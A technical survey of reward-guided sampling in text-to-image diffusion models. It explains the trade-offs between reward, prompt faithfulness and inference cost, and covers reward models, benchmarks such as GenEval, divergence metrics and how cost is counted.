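# Trade-offs between reward, prompt faithfulness and inference cost in reward-guided diffusion sampling

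## Reward-guided sampling and its three competing aims

Reward-guided sampling steers an image generator while it runs, without changing its weights. A text-to-image diffusion model turns random noise into a picture over many small steps. A reward is a number that a scoring function assigns to the finished picture, such as a prediction of how attractive people will find it. Reward-guided methods alter the steps, or choose among their results, to raise this number. A user can therefore switch to a new reward without retraining the generator, whereas fine-tuning needs a training run for each reward. The unchanged generator is the *base model*, and the score that a method tries to raise is its *target reward*.

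Raising the reward nearly always increases inference cost, the computation needed for each picture. *Prompt faithfulness*, how fully the picture shows what the text prompt describes, can fall, hold steady or improve, depending largely on what the reward measures. In *CoDe*, Singh, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025) judge their own sampling method on reward, instruction following and inference cost.

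### From noise to image

Most current image generators descend from the recipe that Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, laid out. Training takes a real image x₀ and mixes Gaussian noise ε into it:

x_t = √ᾱ_t · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

The number ᾱ_t shrinks from almost 1 to almost 0 as t runs from 0 to T, so x_T is practically pure noise. A neural network, the denoiser ε_θ, receives x_t and t and learns to predict the noise. To generate a picture, the sampler draws x_T at random and then repeats one update for t = T, T − 1, …, 1:

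x_{t−1} = (1/√α_t) · [x_t − (1 − α_t)/√(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε_θ(x_t, t)] + σ_t z

Here α_t is the ratio ᾱ_t/ᾱ_{t−1}, and σ_t scales the fresh noise z, which the sampler leaves out at the last step. Each update removes a little of the predicted noise and adds back a smaller amount of new noise. The new noise makes two runs from the same half-finished picture produce different images, and some reward-guided methods depend on this. Ho and colleagues used 1,000 steps; later experiments often use 100 or fewer. Every forward pass of the network is one *denoiser call*, the basic unit of compute.

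For text-to-image generation the network also receives an encoding of the prompt c, so that the model samples from a conditional distribution p(x|c). Conditioning of this kind tends to follow the prompt rather loosely. The usual remedy is classifier-free guidance, which Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, introduced for images with class labels. They trained one network to work both with and without the label, by dropping the label at random during training. With text, an empty caption plays the part of the missing label, as *Implementing and Experimenting with Diffusion Models for Text-to-Image Generation* (2022) explains. At each sampling step the network runs twice and the sampler extrapolates from one prediction past the other:

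ε̃ = (1 + w) · ε_θ(x_t, c) − w · ε_θ(x_t)

A larger w strengthens the condition's influence on the images but also makes them more alike. When Ho and Salimans raised w from 0.3 to 4 on 128 × 128 ImageNet photographs, the Inception score, which is higher when a classifier recognises images with confidence, rose from 158 to 421. Over the same range, FID, a distance between the statistics of generated and real images, worsened from 2.4 to 21.5. The base model therefore has a trade-off even before any reward is added. Guidance also doubles the number of denoiser calls, so 100 steps take 200 calls.

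Flow models such as Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX learn to predict the velocity ε − x₀ along the straight line x_t = (1 − t)x₀ + tε between an image x₀ and noise ε. Sampling starts at t = 1 and follows the predicted velocity back to t = 0.

### Scoring an unfinished picture

Reward models score finished images, while steering calls for a judgement halfway through. The denoiser supplies a rough answer. Solving the noising equation for x₀, with the predicted noise in place of the true noise, gives the *clean estimate*:

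x̂₀ = (x_t − √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε_θ(x_t, c, t)) / √ᾱ_t

This is Tweedie's formula. With a perfectly trained network, x̂₀ equals E[x₀ | x_t], the probability-weighted average of all the finished images that x_t could still become. The sampler already computes ε_θ for its next step, so the estimate adds almost no computation. Scoring the estimate takes more. Most current models denoise a compressed version of the image, so a decoder has to turn the estimate into pixels before the reward model can run.

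Late in sampling, all the possible finished images look nearly the same, so their average is close to any one of them. Early on, they may have different objects in different places, and their average is a blur that resembles none of them. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) states the general condition that replacing a whole distribution with its mean is accurate only where the distribution concentrates tightly around that mean. *Diffusion Tree Sampling* (Jain, Sareen and colleagues, 2025) measured the error for a diffusion model trained on a two-dimensional mixture of Gaussians, and found that the estimates were good at low noise and close to random at the noisiest steps. That is a toy problem, but *Diffusion Steering via Adaptive Reward Estimation and Resampling* (Gourabathina, Tonekaboni and colleagues, 2026) raises the same concern about real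 pictures, where an early preview may lack the details that matter for a complicated prompt. Errors at this stage are a problem because the large features of a picture take shape first.

### The objective and its solution

A sampler that cared about reward alone would produce its highest-scoring image over and over. The standard objective therefore charges for leaving the base model:

J(q) = λ · E_q[r(x, c)] − KL(q ‖ p)

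Here q is the distribution of guided images for a prompt and p is the base model's distribution. The KL divergence, KL(q ‖ p) = E_q[log q(x) − log p(x)], is zero when the two are equal and grows as q puts more probability on images that p rarely produces. It is measured in nats when the logarithms are natural. The *reward weight* λ sets how much the divergence may increase for each unit of reward gained. Some papers write the same objective with an inverse weight, β = 1/λ, on the KL term.

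The maximum has a closed form, and the derivation is short. Take the base distribution, multiply each image's probability by the exponential of its weighted reward, and rescale:

p_λ(x|c) = p(x|c) · exp(λ r(x, c)) / Z, with Z = E_p[exp(λ r(x, c))]

Substituting this into the objective gives J(q) = log Z − KL(q ‖ p_λ). Since log Z does not depend on q and the KL divergence is never negative, the best choice is q = p_λ, the *reward-tilted distribution*. In *Inference-Time Alignment in Diffusion Models with Reward-Guided Generation*, Uehara, Zhao and colleagues (2025) treat a family of sampling methods as different approximations to this distribution. Gourabathina and colleagues interpret it as the distribution closest to the base model in KL divergence among all those that reach a given mean reward.

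A small example shows what this optimum does and does not preserve. Suppose a prompt has only three possible images, A, B and C. Image C is the only one that fails to show what the prompt asks for, but it has the highest reward.

| | Follows prompt | Reward | Base model | λ = 1 | λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image A | yes | 0 | 60% | 28% | 1% |
| Image B | yes | 1 | 30% | 38% | 13% |
| Image C | no | 2 | 10% | 34% | 86% |
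| Mean reward | | | 0.50 | 1.06 | 1.85 |
| KL divergence (nats) | | | 0 | 0.30 | 1.69 |

At λ = 1 the weights are 0.6, 0.3e and 0.1e², which sum to about 2.15, and dividing by that sum gives the shares in the table. The objective is 1.06 − 0.30, or about 0.77. The base model scores 0.50, and a sampler that always produced image C would score 2 − 2.30 = −0.30. The KL term therefore prevents collapse onto image C, but the share of unfaithful images still more than triples. This increase is not a sampling error, since these shares are the exact optimum. The KL term depends only on probabilities, not on what an image shows. Dropping image C while keeping A and B in proportion would give a divergence of only 0.11 nats. A divergence of 0.30 is therefore possible whether all the images are faithful to the prompt or a third of them are not.

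Real models have far too many possible images for anyone to compute Z, and the sampler has to act one step at a time. What it would need is the *value function*, which summarises the rewards still reachable from a noisy picture:

V_t(x_t) = (1/λ) · log E[exp(λ r(x₀, c)) | x_t]

If each denoising step drew x_{t−1} with probability proportional to p(x_{t−1} | x_t, c) · exp(λ V_{t−1}(x_{t−1})), and the starting noise had the matching tilt, the finished images would follow the tilted distribution exactly. Jain and colleagues describe the approximations used in practice. The expected reward replaces V (some papers, including Singh and colleagues', define the value function that way), and then the reward of the clean estimate, r(x̂₀, c), replaces the expected reward. For a noisy picture that could still become A, B or C with the base probabilities, the true value is 0.77 at λ = 1 and 1.28 at λ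 = 3, while the expected reward is 0.5 in both cases. The clean estimate is a blurred overlay of the three, and its reward could be almost anything.

### Selection: best-of-N

The simplest approximation avoids unfinished pictures entirely. Best-of-N generates N complete images independently and keeps the one with the highest reward:

x_best = argmax r(x_i, c) over i = 1, …, N, with each x_i drawn from p(x|c)

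Best-of-N sampling needs no gradient and no clean estimate, so it works with any reward that a program can compute, including file size. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, derived its output distribution for a finite set of possible outputs with distinct rewards. An output's probability is F^N − G^N, where F is the chance that a base sample scores no higher than that output and G is the chance that it scores strictly lower. They also proved that the divergence from the base model is at most log N − (N − 1)/N, a formula that earlier papers had treated as exact. They studied language models, but note that later work by Mroueh extends the bound to continuous outputs such as those of diffusion models.

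In the three-image example, best-of-4 produces images A, B and C 13%, 53% and 34% of the time. Its mean reward is 1.21, and its KL divergence from the base model is 0.52 nats, below the upper bound of 0.64. A tilted distribution with the same mean reward (λ of about 1.25) has a smaller divergence, 0.47 nats, as the theory requires. But it is less faithful to the prompt, because it produces image C 42% of the time. This is a good reason not to treat KL divergence as a measure of prompt faithfulness.

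Best-of-N uses all of its extra compute to finish images that it then discards. Gourabathina and colleagues count 800 denoiser calls and 4 reward queries for best-of-4 at 100 steps, and 1,600 calls and 8 queries for best-of-8. Compute grows in proportion to N, but the bound on divergence from the base model grows only with the logarithm of N, so even best-of-1,000 stays within 5.9 nats. This makes it hard to move far from the base model, which has both benefits and drawbacks. If only one base sample in twenty gets the prompt right, four tries include a correct image less than a fifth of the time, and an even chance takes about fourteen. Blockwise selection, which chooses among partial images every few steps, is meant to achieve the same gain with fewer candidates.

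### Gradient guidance

The other basic approach spends its computation on a single picture. An ordinary denoising step draws x_{t−1} from a Gaussian with mean μ_θ and variance σ_t². The ideal step multiplies that Gaussian by exp(λV). Over the short distance of one step V is nearly a straight line, and a Gaussian times the exponential of a straight line is another Gaussian of the same width with a shifted mean. Uehara and colleagues derive the shift, which is λσ_t² times the gradient of V. Putting the reward of the clean estimate in place of V gives the update behind diffusion posterior sampling (DPS), a method first built to restore damaged or incomplete images:

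x_{t−1} = μ_θ(x_t, c, t) + λσ_t² · ∇_{x_t} r(x̂₀(x_t), c) + σ_t z

At every step, the sampler runs the denoiser, forms the clean estimate, decodes and scores it, computes how the score changes with x_t, and adjusts x_t to raise the score. In practice, the strength of this adjustment is a tunable setting; Singh and colleagues varied it from 1 to 50 in a toy experiment.

Computing the gradient is slow and memory-intensive because x̂₀ depends on x_t through the denoiser. The backward pass must therefore go through the reward model, the decoder and the denoiser, while keeping the intermediate results of all three in memory. *Stitched Value Model for Diffusion Alignment* (2026) reports 52.8 seconds and 56.4 GB of peak memory per image for DPS on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. Its alternative avoids this long backward pass by scoring noisy images directly with a separately trained network, and took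 16.5 seconds and 26.0 GB with the same type of reward. Most of the running time of DPS went into the backward pass, which a count of forward passes would leave out.

Gradient guidance also requires a differentiable reward, so it cannot use file size as the reward. Following a scoring network's gradient also closely resembles an adversarial attack on that network, as Ho and Salimans pointed out for guidance by an image classifier. The picture may drift towards features that raise the score by exploiting the scorer's errors, which is called *over-optimisation* or reward hacking. Selection can also favour such pictures, but only when the base model produces them by chance.

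### When reward and faithfulness agree

Aesthetic predictors and file-size rewards take only the image as input. They can't penalize an image for missing an object in the prompt, so they affect faithfulness only incidentally, through whatever features high-scoring images happen to share. ImageReward and PickScore, two models of human preference, also take the prompt as input. In the three-image example, a reward that gave image C −1 instead of 2 would cut its share at λ = 1 from 10% to 2.5%, and increasing reward would also increase faithfulness.

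The DPS measurements in *Stitched Value Model for Diffusion Alignment* mostly fit this pattern. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, guidance by an aesthetic predictor raised the aesthetic score from 5.31 to 5.73, but lowered ImageReward from 0.95 to 0.82 and the score from CLIP, a network that rates how well an image matches a caption, from 28.86 to 28.16. Guidance by HPSv2, a preference model that reads the prompt, raised its own score by nearly a fifth and left CLIP and ImageReward unchanged, although both fell slightly on the Large version of the model. Using CLIP itself as the reward raised the CLIP score to 33.01 but, unexpectedly, lowered ImageReward to 0.50. That is a larger drop than the aesthetic predictor caused, even though CLIP rewards only prompt match and ImageReward also takes the prompt into account. ImageReward combines faithfulness with general appeal, and the figures do not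 show how much each contributed to the drop.

Selection seems to harm prompt faithfulness less. The same work tested best-of-N with the aesthetic predictor on GenEval, which checks pictures for the requested objects, counts, colours and positions. The GenEval score rose from 0.65 to 0.66 on the Large model and fell from 0.62 to 0.61 on FLUX. It fell further on Medium, from 0.62 to 0.56, but the Medium baseline may have come from different sampler settings, since selecting by HPSv2 raised HPSv2 itself by only 0.002 on Medium, compared with 0.015 on Large.

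Gourabathina and colleagues found a clear gain from a prompt-aware reward. Best-of-4 with ImageReward raised the GenEval score from 45.3 to 53.9 out of 100 on Stable Diffusion 1.4, and from 54.0 to 63.0 on the larger SDXL. Two gradient methods guided by CLIP, Universal Guidance and FreeDoM, lowered the Stable Diffusion 1.4 score to 40.4 and 38.2 respectively. Both the reward and the method differ in that comparison, so it doesn't show which caused the drop. The results also depend on the test. When GPT-4o rated pictures of unusual single objects, the same two gradient methods beat the base model, FreeDoM by 13 points.

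The usual safeguard is to keep the sampler close to the base model because, as Beirami and colleagues explain, a small KL divergence largely preserves what the original model could do. This does not help with prompts the base model could not handle in the first place. On GenEval's position prompts, which ask for one object beside or above another, Stable Diffusion 1.4 scores 5 out of 100. If a base model gets a prompt right in 5% of samples, a sampler that always gets it right must have a KL divergence from the base model of at least log 20, or about 3.0 nats, so any tighter limit rules that sampler out. Choosing the best of 4 samples by ImageReward raised the position score to 6, and choosing the best of 8 raised it to 7, a gain of perhaps one or two prompts. Either the candidates hardly ever contained a correct layout, or ImageReward did not rank the correct one first.

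## How reward, prompt faithfulness and cost are measured

Best-of-8 sampling barely raised Stable Diffusion 1.4's score on GenEval's position prompts, and GenEval's scoring method may be part of the reason. The benchmark determines position from the boxes that an object detector draws around the two objects, and it can mark a correct image as wrong if the boxes overlap too much. Many measurements in this field similarly rely on a neural network that makes systematic errors and may share its architecture or training data with the reward model it is supposed to check.

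### Reward models

The LAION aesthetic predictor is the simplest learned reward in common use. It is a small network that estimates how highly people would rate an image's visual quality, using the image's vector from CLIP. CLIP is a pair of networks that turn images and captions into vectors. It learned from 400 million captioned images to give an image and its caption similar vectors.

ImageReward, PickScore and HPSv2 learned from choices that people made between images generated from the same prompt. Such a model gives each image a score r, and training adjusts the scores until they predict the choices:

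P(x₁ preferred to x₂ | c) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x₁, c) − r(x₂, c)]))

In this formula, known as the Bradley–Terry model, a lead of one point means that 73% of people would pick the higher-scoring image, and a lead of two points means 88%. The predictions depend only on the difference between scores, so adding ten points to every image for one prompt would not change them. This makes raw scores hard to compare across prompts. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) estimated the reward distribution for 20 prompts from 50 images each, and found that the highest reachable reward also varied from prompt to prompt. A gain averaged over a benchmark may therefore come mostly from the prompts with the most room for improvement.

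Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025) point out in *HPSv3* that these three models learned mainly from pictures by Stable Diffusion and its variants. Their model, HPSv3, adds images from newer generators and real photographs to the training data. It also replaces CLIP with Qwen2-VL, a vision-language model that takes images and text together. HPSv3 outputs a mean and a spread for each image rather than a single score, and training averages the formula above over both images' possible scores. This reduces the effect of pairs that annotators may have judged wrongly.

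Preference models of 2026 have gone in two directions, toward more data and toward explicit reasoning. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes a model that learned from about 5 million votes on the Arena leaderboard, covering more than 100 generators. The paper notes that this reward does not explicitly monitor adherence to the prompt, and adds separate rewards for that. The model in *RubricRM* (2026) reasons explicitly, first writing a weighted list of criteria for the prompt and then scoring two images on each criterion. Because it scores only two images at a time, a sampler that used it to choose among many candidates would have to run a tournament.

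*Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, 2025) tests how well such scores match human choices on 1,000 pairs of images with a clear human preference. The last column of the table gives each model's accuracy on these pairs, where guessing would score 50%.

| Reward model | Uses the prompt | Underlying network | Human comparisons in training data | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
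| Aesthetic predictor | no | CLIP | none (ratings of single images) | not tested |
| ImageReward | yes | BLIP | 137,000 | 54.0% |
| HPSv2 | yes | CLIP | 798,000 | 54.7% |
| PickScore | yes | CLIP | 584,000 | 58.6% |
| HPSv3 | yes | Qwen2-VL | 1.17 million | 60.2% |
| RubricRM (9B) | yes | Qwen3.5 | 31,835 | 72.0% |

The human annotators agreed with one another 95.3% of the time on these pairs. The comparison is harsh because Hu and colleagues had removed the easy pairs, on which nine language-model judges almost always chose the same image. In 57% of the pairs, both images came from the same generator, as they always do in best-of-N sampling. The five strongest judges all did worse on those pairs. Gemini 3 Pro, the best of them, agreed with people on 70% of same-generator pairs and 80% of the others.

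The age of the reward models explains some of the poor results. Ma, Shui and colleagues tested PickScore on two preference datasets, neither of which was its own, and its accuracy fell from 79.8% on the older one to 65.6% on the newer one. HPSv2 fell from 83.3% to 65.3%, but it had an advantage on the older dataset, which was built for it. HPSv3 had the same advantage on the newer dataset, where it reached 76.9%, so the much lower 60.2% in the table is probably a better guide to its accuracy on unfamiliar pairs.

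Preference models also overlook defects that people notice at once. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) assembled 202 pairs of images in which one was sound and the other had a visible artifact. Typical artifacts in their work include duplicated limbs and distorted rackets. ImageReward scored the sound image higher in 133 pairs, HPSv2 in 108 and the aesthetic predictor in only 84, so the aesthetic predictor favoured the defective image more often than not. *Follow-Your-Preference++* (2026) found that HPSv2 and PickScore also have biases in brightness, composition and colour scheme. Over-optimisation exploits such biases. The developers of the Arena model randomly altered brightness, contrast and saturation during training to make it less sensitive to such features.

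### Scoring faithfulness with CLIP and with questions

CLIPScore, the oldest of the common faithfulness measures, is the cosine of the angle between CLIP's vectors for the image and the prompt. Some papers multiply the cosine by 100 and others by 2.5, so 28.8 and 0.72 can be the same result. CLIP represents the whole prompt with one vector, and the score often misses errors of composition, such as a brown dog and a black cat where the prompt asked for a black dog and a brown cat. CLIP also cuts off any text after 77 tokens.

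On the pairs from Hu and colleagues, CLIPScore agreed with people 51.0% of the time. Ma, Shui and colleagues had people rank 11 generators and found that the rankings had a rank correlation of 0.30 with CLIPScore and 0.76 with the aesthetic predictor. The aesthetic predictor ignores the prompt, so its higher correlation suggests that the human rankings mostly reflected visual appeal. The rankings are therefore a poor test of whether CLIPScore measures faithfulness.

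VQAScore is the probability that a vision-language model assigns to "Yes" when asked whether an image shows the prompt. It handles word order and relations better than a single cosine similarity, but it covers the whole prompt at once and doesn't identify which part went wrong. TIFA instead uses a language model to break the prompt into several questions and reports the fraction that the vision-language model answers correctly. It can miss a requirement if the language model doesn't generate a question about it.

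More elaborate scores are not always better. Saxon (2024), in *Who Evaluates the Evaluations?*, found that TIFA and similar metrics did not significantly outperform CLIPScore, particularly on a hard set of naturally occurring errors from image generators. Vision-language models have improved a great deal since then, so the finding is more a reason for caution about old evaluations than about current ones.

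T2I-CompBench uses a question-answering version of BLIP to score colours, shapes and textures, the object detector UniDet to score spatial relations, and a weighted average of these scores and CLIPScore for complex prompts. ImageReward is also built on BLIP, so when it guides sampling, any gains on colour, shape and texture may partly reflect errors shared by the reward and the benchmark.

DrawBench is a set of 200 prompts in 11 categories, which researchers combine with a grader of their choice. *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps* (Ma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) used the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash to rate each picture from 0 to 100 on accuracy to the prompt, originality, visual quality, internal consistency and emotional resonance, then averaged the five ratings into a final grade. Only the accuracy rating concerns faithfulness, so a picture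 could lose 20 points for accuracy and keep its grade by gaining 5 on each of the other four.

Scores also depend on the grader. GPT-4o, which has graded many text-to-image benchmarks, agreed with people on 60.3% of the pairs from Hu and colleagues. They consider it no longer suitable for evaluating the best current generators. If a company changes or withdraws a proprietary grader, nobody can reproduce the old scores.

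### How GenEval drifted from human judgement

GenEval has 553 short prompts in six categories: one object, two objects, colour, counting, position, and colours assigned to two different objects. A detector finds the objects, CLIP classifies their colours after a mask removes the background, and their positions are calculated from the bounding boxes. When the benchmark was published in 2023, its results matched human judgement on 83% of images, and on 91% of those on which the annotators were unanimous.

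The detector was not updated as image generators changed. It had been trained on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs that usually show dining tables from above, with chairs or people around them. When the 2025 model Bagel drew a bare table from another angle, the detector misidentified it as a bench, and the image was marked as a failure. In *GenEval 2*, Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of such errors. They generated one image per prompt with eight models, then did the same with more detailed prompts for six of those models. They asked three people whether each image matched its prompt, which gave 23,226 annotations. The table shows the results for seven of the models with the original prompts.

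| Generator | GenEval score | Score from people |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8 | 42.5 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 53.5 | 56.6 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 69.6 | 77.0 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 62.9 | 73.1 |
| Bagel | 78.8 | 87.7 |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4 | 92.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4 | 93.1 |

GenEval's error reaches 17.7 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, while papers often claim progress based on gains of 2 or 3 points. The error can also reverse a ranking. GenEval places Bagel above Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, but people placed Gemini more than 5 points ahead. With the more detailed prompts, people gave FLUX.1-dev, Bagel, Qwen-Image and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image scores of at least 94.8, so the benchmark can show little further improvement.

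How much GenEval's errors distort results for reward-guided sampling depends on the base model. Its scores were within about 3 points of human judgments on Stable Diffusion 2.1 and XL, but 10 points too low on FLUX. Comparing FLUX with and without guidance removes this error only if guidance doesn't change the detector's mistakes. A reward that favours unusual viewpoints or saturated colours could cause more false rejections, which would look like a loss of faithfulness. *EPIC* (2026) suggests that false rejections can be common: GPT-5.5 re-examined 227 of the method's images that GenEval had failed and judged 190 correct. That audit used a model instead of human judges, and it covered only the failures, so it could not detect images that GenEval had wrongly passed.

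The replacement, GenEval 2, has 800 prompts with between 3 and 10 "atoms", meaning objects, attributes, relations or counts. People judged the best model's images fully correct on only 35.8% of the prompts they checked. In their automatic scoring method, Soft-TIFA, Kamath and colleagues ask a vision-language model one question per atom and average the probabilities it assigns to the correct answers. The arithmetic mean estimates the share of atoms that are correct, while the geometric mean estimates whether the whole image is correct. If four atoms have a probability of 0.95 and the fifth has 0.10, the arithmetic mean is 0.78 but the geometric mean is 0.61.

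With the geometric mean, Soft-TIFA reached an AUROC of 94.5% against human verdicts, compared with 92.4% for VQAScore and 91.6% for TIFA. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct image scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one. The absolute scores are less reliable. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image scored 44.6 under Soft-TIFA but 31.0 in human evaluation. VQAScore also drifted, with each vision-language model becoming less accurate on generators released after it. This affected Soft-TIFA less, although Kamath and colleagues expect that it may also drift over time.

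Several differences could explain why the AUROC on GenEval 2 is above 90% while VQAScore reaches only 58.3% on the pairs from Hu and colleagues. The vision-language models differ, and people judged faithfulness alone for GenEval 2 but overall preference for the other benchmark. Another difference, which matters for sampling, is that AUROC compares images from different prompts, so a metric can do well simply by giving low scores on ten-atom prompts and high scores on three-atom ones. Sampling requires distinguishing between several attempts at the same prompt, which is harder. A high AUROC therefore supports using a metric to evaluate a method's average faithfulness, but is weaker evidence that the metric can choose the best candidate.

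### What human raters add

All these scores are judged against human ratings, but what the ratings measure depends on how the question is worded. Ratings of overall preference mix appeal with faithfulness. Kamath and colleagues asked separately whether the image matched the prompt and whether it was of good quality, so that raters would not mark an accurate image as a poor match because it was ugly. All three raters agreed on whether the image matched the prompt for 85.1% of the images.

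High agreement can also come from discarding difficult cases. Hu and colleagues kept only about half of their annotated pairs after removing ties, near-ties and strong disagreements. Published labels also contain mistakes. *RubricRM* reports mismatched images and wrong preferences in GenAI-Bench, a widely used set of human comparisons. Three experts relabelled the pairs, and the project kept only those where all three agreed with each other and with the original label. Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy rose from 73.9% to 84.8% on the remaining pairs. Both removing errors and losing close calls must have contributed to that rise, but it is hard to separate their effects.

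### Measuring divergence from the base model

The KL divergence needs the probability of each image under both the guided sampler and the base model, and nobody can compute these for a large diffusion model in full. Two partial routes exist. For best-of-N there is the upper bound log N − (N − 1)/N. For a sampler that adds noise at every step, it is possible to add up the divergence along the way. If guidance shifts the mean of a step by δ and leaves its noise level σ_t alone, the step contributes

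‖δ‖² / (2σ_t²) nats.

The sum over all steps, averaged over many runs, is an upper bound on the divergence between the finished images, because different sampling paths can end at the same image. This assumes that guidance does not change the starting noise. The formula does not work for deterministic samplers, where σ_t is zero.

These sums grow quickly. Stable Diffusion 1.4 denoises an array of 16,384 numbers, so shifting each by 1% of σ_t contributes 16,384 × 0.01² / 2, or about 0.8 nats, per step. Over 100 steps, this adds up to 82 nats, compared with at most about 5.9 nats for best-of-1,000. The larger figure does not necessarily mean that the guided image looks stranger. Both figures are also upper bounds, and one may be much looser than the other.

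Papers on images therefore often use FID instead. It passes two sets of images through Inception-v3, a network that learned to classify photographs, and summarises each set of feature vectors by its mean μ and covariance Σ:

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

This is the exact squared Fréchet distance between two Gaussian distributions, so FID effectively treats the features as Gaussian. Suppose a feature is −1 or +1 with equal probability in one set of images, and follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1 in the other. The formula gives zero even though the two distributions are very different. FID also needs thousands of images to estimate the covariances and comes out too high when there are few, so two values are comparable only if they were computed from the same number of images.

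CMMD drops the Gaussian assumption. It takes CLIP vectors of the images and measures how similar they are within each set and between the sets:

MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

Here x and x′ are two images from one set, y and y′ are two from the other, and k is a similarity that falls from 1 towards 0 as the vectors move apart. CMMD can separate the two distributions in the example above, and it has an unbiased estimate that works with fewer images. But it depends on the chosen width of k and on which image features CLIP encodes. If a CLIP-based reward has guided the sampling, CMMD measures divergence with the same network that the reward uses.

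Neither FID nor CMMD converts into nats, and neither takes the prompts into account. A sampler that produced exactly the base model's images but assigned them to the wrong prompts would have a perfect FID and CMMD against the base model. These metrics can stand in for the KL term only when the reference set is the base model's own images. When the reference set is real photographs, they measure realism, which can improve while the sampler moves away from the base model.

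### Counting the cost

Denoiser calls are the most common unit of cost. The count does not depend on the hardware, but it leaves out the reward model, the decoder and any backward pass. A call to a small network also counts the same as a call to a large one, so Ma, Tong and colleagues switch to estimated FLOPs, the number of arithmetic operations, when they compare models of different sizes. Some papers count reward queries. Ye, Duan and colleagues (2026) prefer this unit in *Spectral Evolution Search* because it equals the number of candidates when the reward model scores every finished image once. It does not include the number of denoising steps per candidate.

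Seconds per image includes all the work needed to generate an image, but the figure applies only to the graphics card, implementation and batch size used in the measurement. Peak memory determines whether a method can run on a given card, and it is a particular problem for gradient methods.

The choice of unit can change which method appears more efficient. Suppose best-of-8 and gradient guidance both use 50 steps without classifier-free guidance. A denoiser call takes 0.1 seconds, decoding and scoring an image takes another 0.1 seconds, and a backward pass takes twice as long as its forward pass. The GPU can process a batch of eight images in 2.5 times the time of one. These figures are invented but not unrealistic. Compute is in units of one denoiser call.

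| Measure of cost | Best-of-8 | Gradient guidance | Cheaper method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denoiser calls | 400 | 50 | gradient guidance |
| Reward queries | 8 | 50 | best-of-8 |
| Compute, forward passes only | 408 | 100 | gradient guidance |
| Compute, with backward passes | 408 | 300 | gradient guidance |
| Seconds, one candidate at a time | 40.8 | 30 | gradient guidance |
| Seconds, all candidates in one batch | 12.8 | 30 | best-of-8 |

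Gradient guidance needs an eighth as many denoiser calls as sampling eight candidates, but it takes more than twice as long when the candidates run in one batch. Leaving out the backward pass would reduce its measured time to 10 seconds and make it look faster than the batch. The right measure depends on the use. Elapsed time is better for someone waiting for one image on an otherwise idle GPU, which has room to run the candidates together. Total compute is better for a busy server, because its batches are already full of other users' prompts and it has little spare capacity for extra candidates.

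### What a fair comparison needs

A *held-out score* evaluates the finished images but does not guide the sampler. It is more useful the more its errors differ from the target reward's. PickScore is a weak check on HPSv2 because both are versions of CLIP trained mostly on similar images. HPSv3 has a different architecture from HPSv2, but its training data extend HPSv2's.

Hong and colleagues trained an image generator, Janus-Pro, to raise HPSv2. Its aesthetic score also rose, while measures of composition and consistency with the prompt clearly fell. Checking only the aesthetic predictor, which also runs on CLIP, would have made the training look successful. The experiment changed the model's weights, and sampling methods usually optimize the reward less strongly, but the overlap between the scores is the same.

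A second judge from another model family helps. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026) scores some of its images with both Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-38B. Changing only the judge's instructions is a weaker safeguard. In Subramaniam, Katz and colleagues' *PreviewDiff* (2026), the judge uses simpler criteria during the search than in the final evaluation. If the same model applied both sets of criteria, it could make the same error about an image both times.

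The methods must also have the same budget, and the result again depends on the unit used to measure it. Subramaniam and colleagues give best-of-N as many judge calls as their own method, which scores partly denoised previews and branches from the promising ones. Best-of-N may use more denoising because it completes an image for every call. But their judge also writes corrections to the prompt, which makes each call longer. Reporting denoiser calls, reward queries and running time would let readers check whether a method wins under all three measures of budget.

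Even at equal cost, one result per method is rarely enough. Nearly every method has a setting that buys more reward at some loss elsewhere, such as the reward weight λ or the number of candidates. Two papers can report different points on what is really the same curve. The standard tool for comparing such curves is the *Pareto frontier*. One setting dominates another if it is at least as good on every aim and better on at least one, and the frontier consists of the settings that no other setting dominates. Here is an example with invented numbers:

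| Setting | Reward | Faithfulness | Relative cost | On the frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.5 | 60 | 1 | yes |
| Method A, mild | 0.8 | 58 | 4 | yes |
| Method A, strong | 1.0 | 50 | 4 | yes |
| Method B | 0.7 | 57 | 4 | no |

At its mild setting, A beats B on both reward and faithfulness at the same inference cost, so B is off the frontier. If the paper on A had reported only the strong setting, B would have looked like a reasonable compromise, with less reward but more faithfulness. Mild and strong A are both on the frontier, and the choice between them depends on how much faithfulness a user will give up for more reward.

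Using the base model for a random half of the prompts and strong A for the other half would give an average reward of 0.75, a faithfulness of 55 and a cost of 2.5. A new method improves the trade-off only if its averages are better than this mixture's. A method could lie on a frontier and still do badly on an aim that the frontier leaves out. Ye and colleagues plot quality against computational cost, whereas *EvalGIM* (2024), a software library for evaluation, plots prompt consistency, diversity and realism but not cost.

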